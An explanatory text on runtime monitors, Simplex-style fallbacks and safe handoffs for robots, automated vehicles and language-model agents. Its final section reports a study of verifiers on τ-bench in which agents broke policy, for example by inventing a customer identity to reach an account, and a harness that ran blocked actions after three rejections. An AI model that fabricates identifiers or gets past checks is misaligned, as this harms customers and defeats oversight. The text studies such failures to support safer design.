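- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. If the controller chooses an inflow of 1, the monitor replaces this with a command that the engineer has proved safe.
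- The model monitor compares successive sensor readings. After two seconds at 0.2, the tank should contain 9.9 litres. If the sensor shows 9.6, the tank may be leaking, and the proof no longer applies.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, a setting of 0.2 could bring the level to 10.1 litres before the next check. The monitor therefore rejects any setting above 0.15.

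A monitor that only checked for an overflow would be simpler, but it would react after the water was on the floor.

The theorem prover derives the model monitor from the claim that the change from the previous reading to the current one is consistent with the model. It simplifies this claim as far as it can before the machine runs. The conditions that remain unproved are plain arithmetic, and the monitor checks them with the actual readings. These checks take little computation because the difficult reasoning is already complete.

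If reality can depart from the model by any amount between two readings, no controller can guarantee safety. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require a known limit on how far it can deviate. Without one, the monitors still detect departures at each reading, but the fallback may fail to keep the system safe.

The monitors also ignore variables that aren't in the model, such as the water's temperature, so, like HYDRA's monitors, they can't detect side effects the model leaves out.

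A planning agent can do a simpler version of these checks. Before each action, it checks with its sensors that the preconditions hold, and afterwards it checks that the effects have occurred. The hospital robot would then notice the beds when it tried to move to room 4 and didn't arrive. With a camera and a predicate for a clear path, it could notice them before setting off.

### Simplex and recoverable states

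In the Simplex design, a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one that nobody can fully verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list within a time limit. A verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks the order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow verified one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

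An aircraft can't undo a turn the way a sorting program can discard a wrong list. When Simplex controls a machine, it therefore checks whether the trusted controller could still take over after the next command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the plane within the conditions the simpler one can handle.

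*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this range as the set of recoverable states. If the trusted controller takes over in any of them, it keeps the system in the set. The recoverable states are only some of the safe states. For example, a robot moving at full speed 10 cm from a patient is still in a safe state because it hasn't hit anyone, but it can't stop in time. The switching rule has to hand over control before the system leaves the recoverable set, with a margin for what can happen before the next check.

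For a robot moving towards an obstacle at constant speed v, with braking rate b and a time τ between checks, the distance at which it must switch is

v²/(2b) + vτ.

A robot moving at one metre per second, checking ten times per second and braking at 1 m/s², needs 0.6 metres to stop. If it has to brake at only 0.25 m/s² to avoid spilling the soup it is carrying, it needs 2.1 metres. A fallback that didn't account for the soup would either brake too late or throw hot liquid forwards.

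The soup shrinks the set of states from which the fallback can recover, and it is often hard to know exactly how small that set is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is still limited by how well engineers can describe these states. Rules prepared in advance need little computation, but if the description is too narrow, they stop the robot more often than necessary.

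### What the fallback has to guarantee

Simplex requires an advance proof that the trusted controller keeps the system within the recoverable set. The decision program that switches between the controllers must also be correct. The trusted controller and the decision program have to run in every control cycle, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system crash can stop them. Running the trusted controller on its own hardware, as Sha suggests, protects it from such a crash.

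The trusted controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced the advance proof with checks made during operation, so even a controller as complex as a neural network can serve as the fallback. They proved that this design is safe and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s whose controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

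*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) requires ModelPlex's fallback to choose only actions that the verified controller model allows. The paper proves that if the monitor catches a bad command before the machine carries it out, the fallback can replace the command and the safety proof still holds. If the physical world has already departed from the model, the paper proves only that the fallback would have kept the modelled system safe if it had stepped in when the departure began. But for a physical machine, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else", so ModelPlex needs the prediction monitor, which acts before the departure can do damage.

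The condition for resuming needs similar care. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller takes over again once the system is "safe and stable". A robot that stopped and resumed at the same distance might stop and start repeatedly whenever someone stood near the limit, so it could stop at 2.1 metres, for example, and resume only at three. A planning agent must also update its state and make a new plan, because the old one assumed a clear corridor. If the same monitor fails often, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model.

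### Learning when the model is wrong

An agent can also try to learn how to return to situations its model covers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines reinforcement learning with ModelPlex monitors. While the model monitor passes, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts, so it learns which safe action works best. When the model monitor fails, the agent may try anything. Rewards encourage it to return to situations the model covers, but nothing guarantees that it stays safe on the way. This seems reasonable in a simulator, which can be restarted after a crash, but not in a hospital corridor.

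Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Discard any candidate that can't explain the last observation.
2. List the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. Choose one of these actions, in one version preferring those that will rule out another candidate.

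Suppose the empty hospital robot can stop within half a metre on a dry floor and two metres on a wet one. If it doesn't know whether the floor is wet, it stays at least two metres from people. To find out, it can brake gently in an empty stretch of corridor. If it slows down as it would on a dry floor, it discards the wet-floor model and may go closer.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate and some action is always safe under all those that remain. The first condition can fail if someone has spilled oil, since neither floor model may then be right. The robot's observations could eliminate both, and the published algorithm would then allow every action, because no model is left to rule any out. A designer should add a rule for that case, such as calling for help. The second condition fails if stopping is unsafe under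 one candidate and moving is unsafe under another.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training runs, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method. They had included the true model among the candidates, so the test confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often engineers would think of the right model.

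| Method | What the fallback or safe action must satisfy | What else the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | An advance proof that it keeps the system in recoverable states | A correct switching program that runs in every cycle |
| Black-Box Simplex | Checks during operation, with no advance proof | Correct checks, completed in time |
| ModelPlex | The verified controller model allows it | A known limit on how far reality departs from the model |
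| Learning with one model (2018) | Nothing, once the model monitor fails | No guarantee after that point |
| Learning with several models (2019) | It is safe under every remaining candidate | An accurate candidate, and always at least one such action |

### Automated vehicles

Carmakers define the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these conditions the operational design domain in its standard J3016. They can include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A vehicle that can drive itself only on dry motorways in daylight needs a fallback for when it starts to rain.

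At level 3 of driving automation, the system asks a person in the vehicle to take over. At level 4, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. The standard defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the vehicle and the situation, the system may stop in the lane, leave the lane before stopping, or drive back to a depot.

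The hospital could write a similar list for its robot: dry floors, no fire alarm, and a nurse within calling distance. Such a list can include conditions the planner has no predicate for, if a sensor or a person can report them. But like the model, it covers only what its writers thought of.

A fallback can also go wrong when the vehicle's software misclassifies the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. It should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic.

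### Transferring a customer to a person

τ-bench is a set of tests in which language-model agents handle customer-service requests. Its airline and retail policies instruct the agent to transfer the customer to a human only if it can't handle the request with the actions it has. If the policy forbids a request, the agent should refuse it instead. This distinction saves staff time and stops customers from getting around a rule by asking for a transfer.

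A newer version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes tasks that "cannot be solved by the agent alone" and require a transfer. It also has telecom tasks in which the customer can act. An agent that can't reach a setting on the customer's phone can ask the customer to change it, just as the hospital robot could ask a passing nurse to move a bed. A transfer is then necessary only if nobody in the conversation can take the missing action.

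The person who takes over needs to know what the agent has already done, such as cancelling a flight that it then couldn't replace. The system should therefore attach the action log whenever it transfers or refuses a request.

### Hot soup in a fire-exit corridor

The beds have stopped the hospital robot in a corridor that serves as a fire exit. Staying there could be dangerous because people leaving in a hurry could run into the robot and the hot bowl. But each alternative depends on something the planner's model may leave out.

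| Fallback | What the robot must know | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | It can safely stay here with its load | It obstructs the exit, and the soup may burn someone |
| Return to the kitchen | The way back is open and the kitchen is still safe | It clears the corridor unless a fire door has closed behind it |
| Complete the step | The surprise doesn't affect the rest of the step, which ends somewhere safer | The beds are in the way |
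| Call for help | Whom to call, what to report and where to wait | Help may take minutes, so the robot still has to choose a place |

Completing the step is sometimes clearly best. If the robot is lowering the bowl onto a table when its battery warning comes on, it should finish, because stopping would leave the bowl hanging over the edge. Returning works well after moves, which the robot can usually reverse, but it can't undo heating soup or get back a tray that someone has taken.

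The original hospital model doesn't represent where the robot may wait, so the planner can't distinguish these cases. An engineer could add a predicate `refuge` for places where the robot can stand with a hot load, such as the kitchen and an alcove off the corridor. Before each move, the planner would check that the robot could still reach a refuge if the next step failed. A route through a door that closes during a fire alarm wouldn't count. The states that pass this check would be the planner's equivalent of Simplex's recoverable states.

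With that addition, the robot backs into the alcove, calls a nurse and waits. It resumes when the nurse has moved the beds and its camera shows a clear path. By then the soup may be cold, so the robot should measure the temperature again before it plans the rest of the delivery. The value of a safe stop included only time and other resources in the earlier comparison, but in a fire exit it must also include the harm a stationary robot can do.

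### The verifier tax

Many language-model agents have a monitor but no separate fallback. After a verifier blocks a forbidden action, the same agent tries again. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. The study tested two language models, each as a plain agent and with each of two kinds of verifier, and ran every task three times in each setup, for 2,970 runs in total.

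A success counted as safe only if the agent broke no rules during the run, such as the rule to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. The table compares the plain agent with the one whose verifier had the rules in its instructions. Successes are percentages of all runs.

| Tasks and model | Plain agent: all successes | Plain agent: safe | With verifier: all successes | With verifier: safe | Tokens used, compared with plain agent |
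|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 times |
| Airline, GLM-4-9B | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 times |
| Retail, GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 times |
| Retail, GLM-4-9B | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 times |

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, so the last column measures the extra computing, called the "verifier tax". The verifier hardly changed the number of successes, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes remained unsafe. The highest rate of safe success in any setting was 5.3%, with the other verifier, which checked actions without the full rules.

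Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals. That figure is hard to reconcile with the GPT-OSS-20B retail runs it comes from, where about 97% of the successful runs still contained a violation. Most violations in those runs involved invented identifiers. In one run of the plain agent, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account without the customer being identified. A verifier that only checks the proposed call may not flag a plausible name. Sah and colleagues recommend tracing every identifier to its source, the same remedy as for made-up card numbers.

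Blocking sometimes worked as intended. When an agent tried to change a flight without checking the customer's identity, the verifier rejected the call and identified the missing check. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. But after rejections on safety grounds, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in only 8 of 25 airline cases and none of the three retail cases. More attempts would probably not have helped, since agents that failed three times in a row kept getting the same objection.

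After three rejections, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, so it had no safe fallback. This affected only 28 runs, and counting them as failures would have changed the outcome of just one. Other limitations matter more. Both models are small, and the same model planned, acted and verified, so a stronger or independent verifier might do much better. The airline tasks are also unreliable, since 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Results on the retail tasks were much the same, but Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication. Their review also includes a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, so blocking actions can prevent harm even when it doesn't help complete the task.

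In Sha's sorting example, when a check fails, a different program that can be trusted to finish the job takes over. Sah and colleagues' verifier instead returned the job to the agent that had just made the mistake. An airline could let the agent retry once and then transfer the customer to a person, along with the rejected tool call and the reason it was rejected.
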